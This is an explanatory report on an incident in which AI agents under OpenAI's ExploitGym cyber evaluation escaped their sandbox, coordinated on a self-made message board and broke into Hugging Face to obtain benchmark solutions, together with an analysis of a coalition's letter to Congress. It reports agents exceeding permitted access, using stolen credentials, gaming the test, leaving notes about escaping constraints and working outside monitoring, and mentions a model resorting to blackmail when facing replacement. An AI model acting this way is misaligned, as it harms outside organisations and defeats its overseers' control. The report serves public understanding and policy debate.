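# The public interest coalition's call for Congress to investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face hack

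## What was known about the hack when the letter was written

In July 2026, AI systems that OpenAI was testing internally got out of their test environment, reached the open internet and broke into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face. On July 31, a group of 43 organisations and 10 academics and other individuals asked the US Congress to investigate, in *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026) from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen. They also asked Congress to examine whether frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, needs stronger legal safeguards and independent oversight during development and testing. They wrote ten days after OpenAI had admitted that its models were responsible, and before OpenAI had finished its own review. Nearly everything they could know came from the two companies' public statements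 and from news reports, some of which relied on anonymous sources.

### The companies, the agents and the test

OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Hugging Face, a startup that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) says is based in New York, runs an online library where developers share AI models and datasets. Many companies and researchers build on what they download from it, so a break-in there could in principle affect them too.

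The intruder was one or more AI agents. An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as running commands on a computer, to carry out many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. Developers usually test agents in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a model's actions from reaching other systems. The isolation is seldom total, because agents need software to work with. OpenAI's sandbox had no direct internet connection, but the models could install software packages through a server inside the company.

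The test was ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare models. The paper *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) introduced it in May and has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several universities. The benchmark tests whether an AI agent can turn a vulnerability into an exploit. A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that somebody might be able to abuse, and an exploit is a working attack that abuses it. Building an exploit from a vulnerability is difficult even for human specialists. In each of the 898 tasks, the agent receives a program with a known flaw, a description of that flaw and an input that triggers it. The agent must then build an attack that runs code it has no permission to run. All the flaws come from real software: 520 tasks use ordinary applications, 185 use the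 engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, and 193 use the core of the Linux operating system.

Each test machine holds a secret string of characters, the "flag", which an agent can read only if its attack works. A second AI agent then reviews the record of the attempt and rejects it if the first agent took a shortcut, such as using an easier flaw or copying a published exploit. Wang and colleagues had therefore anticipated modest cheating. The best model in their trials, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, solved 157 tasks within a two-hour limit, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 120, each less than a fifth of the benchmark.

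ExploitGym uses flaws that people have already found and reported. A zero-day vulnerability is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, and so has had no days to repair. Ordinary updates give no protection against it. OpenAI says that its models discovered a zero-day during the test and used it to get out.

### An intrusion without a known author

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to disclose the hack publicly, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated July 16. The company reported that earlier that week it had detected an intrusion into part of its production infrastructure, the systems that run its live service. An autonomous agent system had carried out the attack from start to finish. The intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, the keys and passwords that Hugging Face's services use. The company had found no tampering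 with the public models and datasets on its site, but it was still determining whether the attack had affected customers' or partners' data. It had reported the attack to law enforcement.

Hugging Face could not name the model behind the attack. It said the model could be either a commercial one that someone had tricked into ignoring its rules or an unrestricted open-weight one, whose files anyone can download and run. Neither possibility covered a developer's own test going wrong. The following week, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, wrote that the company had in fact suspected a frontier laboratory because the agent was so sophisticated, as quoted in Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* (2026).

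According to the notice, Hugging Face's staff needed AI to analyze a log of more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstruct what had happened. They first tried commercial frontier models, but safety filters blocked the work because it involved real attack code. They then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on their own machines. The commercial models' safeguards had hindered the defenders, while the attacking models turned out to have been running with theirs reduced.

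### OpenAI's admission

OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on July 21 that its models had carried out the hack while it was testing them internally. It named one of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, and described another only as a more capable pre-release model. By OpenAI's account, the models used a large amount of computing power looking for a way onto the internet and found one through the zero-day. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to ExploitGym, broke in, and took test solutions from its production database.

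OpenAI had deliberately made the models less likely to refuse hacking tasks and had left off the classifiers, automated filters that stop models in public products from pursuing high-risk cyber activity. It said it wanted to measure the most the models could do. Such tests are commonly run this way, and Wang and colleagues also disabled safeguards for their main experiments, under special access arrangements with the developers. If a model refuses to attempt an exploit, testers learn little about whether it could write one. But without these safeguards, safety depends heavily on the sandbox and whoever is monitoring it. OpenAI conceded that it needed stronger protections during evaluations and better monitoring of internal tests.

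OpenAI wrote that all the evidence suggested the models were "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym and had looked for secret information to help them cheat. Some outside experts found this explanation more plausible than the headlines about a "rogue" AI. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, as saying that the agent had done what it was asked and that its way out "was to cheat, basically". OpenAI's explanation was its own reading of its records, and outsiders had no transcript to check it against.

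A day earlier, OpenAI had described a separate escape. The company had paused a pre-release model that left a sandbox and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*.

### A week unnoticed, and the questions that followed

In its post, OpenAI did not give dates for the attack or say when it had found out. On July 24, Reuters published a chronology in *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026), based on information from Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, and unnamed people familiar with the investigation. Reuters reported that the agent tried to break out of the sandbox around July 9 and that the intrusion at Hugging Face ran from July 11 to July 13. OpenAI realised that its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face's notice of July 16, and its staff found signs of the escape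 in internal logs over the weekend of July 18 and 19. The two companies first spoke about the attack on or around July 20, after Hugging Face had called the FBI.

At least a week therefore passed between the first sign of trouble and OpenAI's recognition of it. OpenAI replied that the report contained "several inaccuracies" but did not answer when Reuters asked what they were. In its own post of July 21, OpenAI said its security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. Both accounts can be true if the post refers to what staff found in the logs that weekend, but Hugging Face had already contained the attack by then. Wolf confirmed the dates of the intrusion and the first contact on the record, while the more damaging claim, about when OpenAI understood what had happened, came from two anonymous sources.

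Reuters' sources also described earlier warning signs. An agent had left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, about escaping OpenAI's internal constraints, and monitoring systems had in some cases been disconnected during earlier tests of the models. Reuters could not establish whether either was connected to the agent that attacked Hugging Face. Four people familiar with OpenAI's practices attributed the delay to the company often running several evaluations at once, which produce data so quickly that employees struggle to keep up.

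By the same day, several researchers were asking for more details. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) collected their questions. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wanted far more detail about the case and wanted to know how AI companies use their own systems internally, beyond pre-release tests. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who had since left, asked for a detailed transcript. An agent can hand parts of a job to subagents, and Schulman wanted to know whether the agent in charge had known about the hacking or whether its subagents had drifted away from its aims. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research organisation Redwood Research, posted 13 points to investigate, including whether the models had colluded. The answers affect the choice of remedy, because clearer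 instructions and a tighter sandbox might help a lot if one model misread the limits of its task, but the problem would be harder to fix if several models coordinated to get round those limits.

OpenAI answered few of these questions at the time. Its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that the company was still trying to understand everything that had happened, and a spokesperson promised a technical report when its review was complete.

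### The last disclosures before the letter

Hugging Face published a technical timeline on July 27. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) uses it to date the whole attack from July 9 to July 13, which fits Reuters' chronology if the first two days were the escape from OpenAI. The agent had taken about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, was struck by the agent's caution: whenever it issued a destructive command to Hugging Face's cloud systems, it used a mode that only simulates the result. This was the best independent support for OpenAI's account of the motive, since it came from the victim's own logs, but it is evidence only about damage, and an agent can steal credentials without breaking anything.

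The next day OpenAI added seven points to its original post. It said the unnamed model was an internal research prototype that it had never meant to release, and that since the incident it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access. It also said that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. That statement had some commercial importance at the time. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington that week to press for a quick rollout of the company's latest model, which it identified as the one that had hacked Hugging Face. OpenAI's update did not list every model that had taken part, and Brockman had told Forlini the week before that the two in the original post were only the ones OpenAI had chosen to mention.

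In the update, OpenAI also reported that its models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other online services. The models used two of these accounts to help carry out the attack and only read what was in the other two. OpenAI mentioned in passing that models had also entered "a few accounts" belonging to others during evaluations other than the ExploitGym run, but said it had seen nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face intrusion.

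One outside account belonged to a customer of Modal Labs, a company that hosts other firms' code. Modal's chief technology officer confirmed the access on July 28, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026), and Hugging Face then amended its timeline to say that Modal's own infrastructure had not been compromised. A day later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing one unnamed source, reported that an outside system the agent had entered was linked to CyberGym, the project behind ExploitGym. If so, the agent was still pursuing its assigned task after leaving the sandbox.

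In its last update before the letter, on July 29, OpenAI said that the security firm CrowdStrike was among the advisers helping to validate its understanding of what the models had done. It also said that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research would assess the models' behaviour and publish their findings. The signatories had neither that analysis nor OpenAI's technical report on July 31. Both came out on August 26, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). At the time of the letter, it was also unclear whether the FBI had opened an investigation, and OpenAI had not explained which of its internal controls had failed.

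### Federal law on July 31

No federal statute then set binding safety requirements for frontier AI. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but it was still a proposal, and Bullock thought it would do more harm than good as written because it would displace so much state law. States had acted first. Lehane (2026), in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, writing as OpenAI's chief global affairs officer the day before Hugging Face's notice, pointed to frontier safety legislation in California, New York and Illinois. President Trump's executive order of June 2 relied on voluntary cooperation, giving agencies until August 1 to design a framework for developers to engage with the government before releasing a model, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump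 Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). Federal criminal law against breaking into computers applied to people who used AI to do it, but it set no standard for how a company should contain a model during a test.

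## What the letter asks for, how it argues and who signed it

The signatories wanted Congress to fill this gap in federal law, but they wrote very little about how it should do so. Most of their letter is an argument that the gap is dangerous and that the incident proves it.

### Two requests and a condition about the states

In one sentence near the top, Public Citizen's letter asks Congress to investigate the hack immediately and to examine whether the development and testing of frontier AI "require stronger statutory safeguards and independent oversight". Congress writes statutory safeguards into law, so a company cannot drop them when they become inconvenient.

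Congress could grant either request without the other. An investigation might reveal an avoidable engineering mistake that calls for no new law. Lawmakers could also legislate without investigating, and some were already trying to. UVA Darden's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance* (2026) reports that members of the House introduced two AI safety bills two days after OpenAI's admission, when nobody outside the company had established how the escape happened.

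At the start of the letter, the signatories ask Congress to examine whether new safeguards are needed, but by the last paragraph they urge it to "establish the safeguards necessary". They had evidently decided before any inquiry that safeguards were needed, which is normal for an advocacy letter. A member of Congress could still accept the first request and reject the second.

The phrase "development and testing" is well chosen because the damage happened during an internal evaluation. Much of the debate about AI rules concerns what a company must do before it releases a model to the public, but a rule that applied only at release would never have covered the research prototype, which OpenAI did not plan to release.

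The signatories also say that any federal law should set a minimum, preserving the states' authority to respond to new AI risks and adopt stronger protections. Demand Progress' *250 Orgs to Congress* describes an earlier letter against banning state AI laws, which the advocacy group organised and which Friends of the Earth and the Tech Oversight Project signed. All three groups also signed the letter of July 31. The condition takes up only part of one sentence in that letter, but it would rule out some of the federal bills proposed at the time.

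### The argument in five steps

The signatories do not number their argument, but it can be laid out like this:

1. OpenAI determined what the system could do, designed the test environment, set the objective and controlled the safeguards.
2. Other organisations bore the cost when the test went wrong.
3. Such incidents will happen again, and the next one may do irreversible harm.
4. Voluntary alliances cannot compel companies to join, set uniform standards, ensure independent evaluation or hold anyone to account.
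5. Congress should therefore put binding safeguards into law, and soon.

OpenAI controlled the test, and most of the evidence for this comes from OpenAI itself. But one part of the claim is too strong, because a developer chooses how to train a model without fully determining what the model will be able to do, which is why it runs tests like ExploitGym. If OpenAI had known that its models could find a zero-day in the sandbox, it would presumably have built a different sandbox.

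The signatories then turn from control to responsibility, which is a matter of judgement. J.B. Branch, who directs Public Citizen's work on federal AI governance, had made the point more bluntly a day earlier. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, Branch (2026) called the incident "a foreseeable governance failure rooted in private decision-making". Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) gives some support to "foreseeable". It reports that safety researchers had warned of such incidents for years and had urged officials to make sure that AI companies had adequate controls, while others often dismissed the warnings as hypothetical or alarmist. But a general warning that some model will one day escape is different from knowing that a particular sandbox will fail. Branch also wrote that OpenAI had intentionally left off the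 safeguards meant to contain the system. OpenAI had left off the filters against high-risk hacking, but the sandbox meant to contain the system was in place and failed.

The claim about who was harmed is also factual, as far as it goes. Neither Hugging Face nor the Modal Labs customer whose account the agents entered had any say in how OpenAI ran its test. Economists call this kind of harm to outsiders an externality, and it is one of the standard reasons for governments to step in. It does not settle what kind of law is needed, since a right to sue for damages would also shift the cost back to OpenAI. The signatories also name the public and critical infrastructure, such as power grids and water systems, among those that might be harmed in future. They concede that the companies contained the incident before it did more significant harm.

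The signers are probably right that it will happen again, but their letter offers weak evidence. The only precedent they cite is a hacking campaign from the previous year in which attackers used Anthropic's Claude models. People chose the targets and directed the models in that campaign, whereas nobody had told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. The two problems need different remedies, because screening customers' requests can limit misuse but can't keep a model contained during its developer's own tests.

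Much better evidence had come out the day before, on July 30, when Anthropic disclosed three incidents, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. In each, a Claude model had reached the internet from a third-party test environment, or while interacting with one, and had then gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing its old cybersecurity evaluations after it learned of OpenAI's incident. The signatories may have finished their text before this disclosure. Meta disclosed a similar breakout within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face hack shows why we shouldn't trust AI* quotes OpenAI's statement that such events would become more common as models with hacking skills spread. None of this shows that the next incident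 will be worse, so that part of the argument remains a judgement about a risk that nobody can yet measure.

The fourth step is close to true by definition, because an alliance that could compel companies to join would not be voluntary. The signatories were referring to the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia, Microsoft, Palantir, Mozilla and others had announced on July 27 with a pledge to build and share open tools, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Hugging Face was among the founders. The alliance did not exist when OpenAI ran its test, so it could not have prevented the incident, and it is odd to fault a tool-sharing project for not punishing its members. Branch was more generous, calling such efforts valuable for spreading technical expertise but no replacement for public accountability.

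The letter has a misprint here. As published, it tells Congress to view the alliance "not as further evidence" that relying only on voluntary commitments has reached its limit. The rest of the paragraph makes clear that the signatories meant the opposite. The stray "not" was still in Public Citizen's web version on August 25.

### Would a law have prevented it?

Even if all four earlier steps are true, the call for legislation follows only if binding rules would work better than the existing arrangements. One company's failure shows that those arrangements did not prevent it, but not that a statute would have. Airlines and chemical plants have accidents under detailed regulation, and nobody can tell from an accident alone whether the rules were too weak, badly enforced or irrelevant.

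To close the gap, the signatories would have to identify a decision that a law would have changed. If a law had required an outside expert to inspect the sandbox before the test, the inspector might well have missed the zero-day. But the inspector might also have objected to any route from the sandbox to a server with internet access, and without that route the flaw would have mattered much less. A requirement to monitor tests as they run looks more promising, because OpenAI took at least a week to recognise what its agents had done. A reporting deadline would have helped less than it might seem if it ran only from the company's discovery of the problem, because Hugging Face had already ended the attack by then.

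State law offers a partial test of the idea, and it may not have required OpenAI to report the breach. California, New York and Illinois already require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", which all three define identically. In a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena wrote that it was "far from clear" whether the breach qualified. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The Next Web, citing Politico, reported that the incident fell outside California's disclosure rules.

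Scott Wiener, the California legislator behind SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill, told Mission Local that the bill would have covered the incident if the governor had signed it. Even if he is right, the law might not have prevented the incident.

A more modest argument fits the evidence better. Laws also serve to inform the public about what went wrong, make a company fix it and penalise the company if it does not. These purposes do not depend on showing that a rule would have stopped the agents in July. Branch came close to making this argument, conceding that none of the mechanisms Public Citizen wants "would eliminate AI risk" and defending them as a way to build trust and democratic accountability. The incident supports the letter quite well on this argument, since outsiders depended on OpenAI for most of the facts.

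The signatories do not, however, weigh the drawbacks of new rules. In the article from UVA Darden, the University of Virginia's business school, the commentator Laseter argues that policy should above all encourage rapid disclosure. Regulations that discourage voluntary reporting could leave both government and industry knowing less. Making reporting mandatory would not fully solve this, because a company can report only what it finds, and it decides how hard to look. Anthropic found its three incidents by voluntarily searching old records. If each discovery carried a heavy penalty, the next company might search less thoroughly. A law could reduce this problem by punishing concealment more severely than the incident itself, but the letter does not address this.

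Another objection concerns the claim that the United States lacks meaningful federal oversight. A commentary in Lawfare, which covers law and national security, warns against concluding from the incident simply that "we need regulation". It points out that the Trump administration had used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw its most advanced models from public availability. OpenAI had also delayed GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the hack, at the government's request. These considerable powers qualify the letter's picture of a government standing by, but delaying a release does not make an internal test safer. The commentary also cites Alan Rozenshtein, a Lawfare editor, who argues that using export controls in this way raises serious due-process problems. Those problems are themselves a reason to want clear rules in a statute.

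The signatories also anticipate the objection that regulation would make the country lose its lead in AI. They answer that leadership includes governing the technology responsibly as well as winning a race for market share. This answer is a statement of values, and the letter gives no estimate of what the safeguards would cost or how much they would slow developers down.

The request for an investigation does not depend on any of these further premises. The reason OpenAI's monitoring had failed was still unknown on July 31, and that was reason enough to ask for one.

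### What the letter leaves open

The signatories name no congressional committee, though several could have claimed jurisdiction. They name no witnesses and set no deadline beyond "immediately". They endorse no bill, although the two House bills had been introduced eight days earlier, and they do not say which agency should provide oversight or whether a new one is needed. "Independent oversight" could mean a federal regulator with inspectors or private auditors paid by the developers. The letter also does not define which models count as frontier AI.

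Public Citizen's own statements were more specific than the letter. According to MLex's summary of the group's announcement of the letter, *OpenAI security incident should be probed by US Congress, coalition says* (2026), the incident required oversight hearings, testimony from OpenAI executives and a factual record of what had occurred. The letter itself does not mention hearings or testimony. In a statement earlier that week, Public Citizen had asked Congress to obtain all relevant incident reports and technical findings. In the same statement, Branch said that Sam Altman should not be allowed to leave Washington before Congress had sought answers from him in public.

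Branch asks in the essay what happened after Hugging Face repelled the intrusion and before OpenAI noticed the activity in its own systems. This is the most useful question for investigators because the answer would show whether OpenAI lacked the right alarms or missed what they recorded, and each failure would call for a different rule.

On legislation, too, Public Citizen went well beyond the text that the coalition signed. Its separate demands included:

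- mandatory incident reporting, independent safety evaluations and cybersecurity standards for frontier AI, along with oversight of exceptionally capable models before deployment;
- regulators with the power to remove AI systems that pose risks, as Public Citizen's *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can't Work* puts it;
- emergency powers, so that the government need not rely on a company to decide whether to pause, contain or disable a dangerous model.

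Oversight before deployment is a poor match for the incident unless "deployment" includes a company's internal use of a model. Emergency powers are also useful only once somebody has noticed the danger, and in July OpenAI had not. Independent evaluation and security standards for the test environment address what failed more directly.

The letter is probably general because dozens of groups can more easily agree that Congress should act than agree on a licensing scheme or an audit rule. But Congress could hold one short hearing and claim to have done what the letter asked. *Tell Lawmakers*, a later petition by the digital rights group Fight for the Future, which did not sign the letter, reuses some of its phrases and partly addresses this problem. It calls for a hearing at which OpenAI, Hugging Face and independent security researchers would testify under oath.

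### The signatories

The published letter lists 43 organisations and 10 individuals, which agrees with the "more than 50" in MLex's summary. Two consecutive entries, "Demand Progress Economic Security Project Action" and "Education Fund", seem to have been scrambled in the layout. They are most likely the Demand Progress Education Fund and Economic Security Project Action, and they count as two organisations either way.

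A copy of Public Citizen's web page from August 2 lists all ten individual signers. By August 25 the page listed nine and no longer included Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School who once headed Israel's authority against money laundering and terrorist financing. The page gives no reason for the change.

A minority of the organisations specialise in AI. The Future of Life Institute, EncodeAI, The Alliance for Secure AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation work mainly on the risks and regulation of AI. Others are consumer and technology policy groups, including Public Citizen itself, Consumer Action, Public Knowledge and the Tech Oversight Project. Common Cause and the Black Voters Matter Fund campaign for democracy and civil rights, and the National Association of Voice Actors represents a profession whose work AI can imitate.

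Environmental groups are the largest bloc. Judging mostly by their names, about a third of the organisations work on climate, energy or pollution, including Friends of the Earth, Stand.earth and Memphis Community Against Pollution. The letter does not mention data centres, electricity or water, the issues that most obviously connect AI to their work. Their signatures show that distrust of AI companies reaches well beyond AI safety, though they add more political weight than technical authority.

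No AI company signed the letter, and its technical authority comes from a few individual signatories, the computer scientists Moshe Vardi of Rice University and Salil Vadhan and Jim Waldo of Harvard. The other individuals include Baobao Zhang, a political scientist at Syracuse University; Maroussia Lévesque, who teaches law and AI at Queen's University; and Eli Pariser, the activist who wrote *The Filter Bubble*.

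FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack* describes the coalition as public interest and left-leaning groups, and suggests that this would not help it with a Republican-controlled Congress. The left-leaning label suits Indivisible or Progressives for Climate but fits The Alliance for Secure AI poorly. Its founder, Brendan Steinhauser, was an early organiser of the conservative Tea Party movement and ran campaigns for Senator John Cornyn and other members of Congress, according to the Wikipedia article *Alliance for Secure AI*. There was unease about the hack on the right too. The opinion piece in the conservative Washington Examiner granted that the "AI doomers" who would use the incident to call for more oversight "have a point".

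The letter is a joint statement and includes few of the signatories' own reasons. The Future of Life Institute had a specific reason to sign, because the incident confirmed its existing worry about safety commitments that companies are free to withdraw. The institute regularly grades nine leading AI companies on risk, and according to KQED it had recently warned that many developers of frontier models were quietly walking back such commitments.

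### The letter to the Trump administration

A day before the letter to Congress, 15 people wrote to President Trump about the same incident. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published their letter, and its president, Brad Carson, led the effort with Steinhauser. They sent copies to the acting attorney general, the secretaries of commerce and homeland security, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios and the national cyber director.

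The signatories asked the administration to open an investigation "with the support of independent auditors". It should determine how the breach occurred, whether the existing safeguards and reporting mechanisms were adequate, and how to prevent another one. The findings would inform further executive action building on the June 2 order. The signatories wanted clear rules on transparency about developers' internal capabilities, tests and incidents, on meaningful evaluation before deployment, and on oversight of the release of models that pose serious risks. These requests are much more specific than the letter to Congress, and the rule on internal capabilities and tests would apply directly to what OpenAI was doing in July.

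The groups behind the two letters overlap. Branch signed for Public Citizen, as did people from Public Knowledge, the Future of Life Institute and Demand Progress's sister organisation, Demand Progress Action. The climate and civil rights groups are absent, and the signatories instead include technical organisations such as FAR.AI and Palisade Research, and individuals such as Nate Soares, an author and AI researcher.

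The two letters also differ in tone and in the precedents they cite. The letter to Trump credits OpenAI with "diligently" reporting the incident, whereas the one to Congress stresses that OpenAI failed to notice it for a week. The letter to Trump also mentions a controlled test in 2025 in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail when it faced replacement. Although nothing escaped in that test, the model acted against its developer's intentions, which makes it a closer parallel than a campaign run by human attackers.

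An executive inquiry would have had some practical advantages. The Justice Department can investigate and prosecute crimes, which Congress cannot do. The Commerce Department houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's office for testing and measuring advanced AI. The White House was already following the incident. *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident* (2026), a Reuters story republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, reported on July 23 that Kratsios had been briefed. A president can also act on findings by order, without waiting for both chambers of Congress to agree.

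An executive order can use only the powers that the Constitution and existing statutes give the president, and a successor can revoke it. Permanent duties for AI developers, with penalties and a funded regulator to enforce them, need an act of Congress. The president would also have had wide discretion over how much of the inquiry to publish. *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*, MacKenzie's press release for Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the requested investigation as "independent", but the letter puts the administration in charge and gives the auditors a supporting role. The administration would then have been judging, among other things, whether its own reliance on voluntary cooperation had been adequate. Congress had its own record of inaction to defend, but its members included opponents of the president who had good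 reason to press the question in public.

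## How the letter's account compares with the later reports

The two August 26 reports, one by OpenAI and one by METR and Redwood Research, support most of what the signatories had claimed on weaker evidence. They also make OpenAI's handling of early warnings look worse than the letter did. But the signatories wrongly thought a single AI system had carried out the attack.

### What the two reports cover

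OpenAI's technical report covers the period from April 20, when agents first left a file of their own on one of its internal servers, to July 20, when the company linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face. It also explains why OpenAI thinks the models misbehaved and what the company has changed since. CrowdStrike, which OpenAI had hired to help its outside lawyers, helped to "validate key findings", but OpenAI does not specify which ones. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found the report notably less technical than Hugging Face's, which included lines of code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI's report is almost entirely text and a table of events.

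The other report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), had a much narrower subject. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is the Redwood scientist who in July had listed 13 points to investigate. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between July 30 and August 16. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and estimate they used about $400,000 worth.

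The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether the ExploitGym benchmark itself contributed. OpenAI asked for the question about ExploitGym. It also chose the period, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the data came from July 7 or later. Everything else was out of scope, including:

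- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and how far the agents had compromised security;
- how OpenAI had run its own investigation and whether its planned fixes would work;
- what agents had done in training since May, and how training had produced the behaviour;
- the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure after July 13;
- whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances;
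- whether the claims in OpenAI's report, which the investigators did not see before publication, were correct.

Most of the letter to Congress concerns safeguards, company decisions and the chance of a repeat, all of which fall within the excluded part. The public still depends on OpenAI's own account of those subjects.

The evidence also grew between visits. OpenAI began by providing about 80 selected transcripts, the step-by-step records of what an agent did and what it wrote while reasoning, and soon added about 200 more. When the investigators traced a sample of the agents' messages back to their senders, they found that most of the senders were missing from this set. OpenAI repeated the test and estimated that the set held roughly 30 percent of the relevant activity. It then supplied about 1,200 transcripts found with a simple text search. The final collection of about 1,300 held a little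 over 90 percent of the activity. OpenAI had originally planned a single two-day visit. A report written after that visit would have described less than a third of the activity, and OpenAI, the company under investigation, would have selected which part.

No human could have read 1,300 transcripts in that time, since many ran to millions of tokens, the short units of text that language models process. Wijk and colleagues therefore delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. They caught it making mistakes, expected that they had missed others, and could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and in one case it failed to make clear that an agent had been deceptive. The count of agents who joined the attack and the figures about their motives rest on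 GPT-5.6 Sol's judgement, so these problems affect them more than the count of agents who used the message board, which comes from a text search.

OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information except a general description of the terms. It limited verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning to thirty, down from more than 100 in the private version, so many of the published excerpts are paraphrases. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except in the places they mark in the text.

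### The sequence of events

The two reports agree on the main dates of the attack, though only OpenAI's covers the weeks before and the days after. Much of the activity took place on Artifactory, a server inside OpenAI from which agents could install software packages. Times are in UTC.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| April 20 | Agents write their first known file to the package server |
| May 12 | An agent leaves a note there asking other agents for a missing file |
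| May 26 | Agents reach the internet through the server; around this time an OpenAI team notices messages between agents and forbidden internet access |
| June 26 | Agents in an ExploitGym test gain administrator rights on the server |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to ExploitGym and let the test continue |
| July 4–6 | The agents' traffic knocks the server out; OpenAI discovers the compromise and rebuilds the server, which clears the messages |
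| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| July 8 | Agents regain internet access and start a new message board |
| July 10 | An agent finds exposed credentials of Hugging Face users and shares them |
| July 11 | Agents extract secrets from Hugging Face's live systems at 04:38 and run their own commands there by 16:07 |
| July 12 | Many agents stop at about 01:30; others gain administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face machines |
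| July 13 | Hugging Face shuts the remaining agents out; agents again gain administrator rights on OpenAI's package server |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| July 19 | An alert at 12:03 prompts an investigation; agents gain administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster; OpenAI begins stopping the tests |
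| July 20 | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its responsibility publicly |
| July 25 | OpenAI stops all training and use of the research model |

This chronology largely confirms the one Reuters published in July, which OpenAI disputed. The July 17 contact is new, and it supports Reuters' central claim that OpenAI recognised its own part only after Hugging Face's notice. OpenAI would be unlikely to have written to Hugging Face as a worried customer if it had suspected its own agents.

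### One system or 1,200 agents

The signatories describe a single AI system that was active for about four days, but OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents at once, each meant to work alone on its own ExploitGym task. Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents that found the message board. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on the unreleased research model and about 5 percent on GPT-5.6 Sol.

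Public Citizen and its co-signatories could not have known this, because OpenAI first described the message board on August 5, at the Black Hat security conference, according to Forlini. Their figure of four days fits the main phase of the attack, but agents had been leaving each other messages for two months by then, and those that attacked OpenAI's own systems continued for another six days.

The board began when an agent concluded that its task was impossible and posted a request for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had joined. The next morning, another agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget took over the first agent's notes and started assigning work. It sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Other agents took charge of parts of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had not put any agent in charge of the others, and the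 leading agents took on that role themselves, which largely answers John Schulman's question about how much the agent in charge had known.

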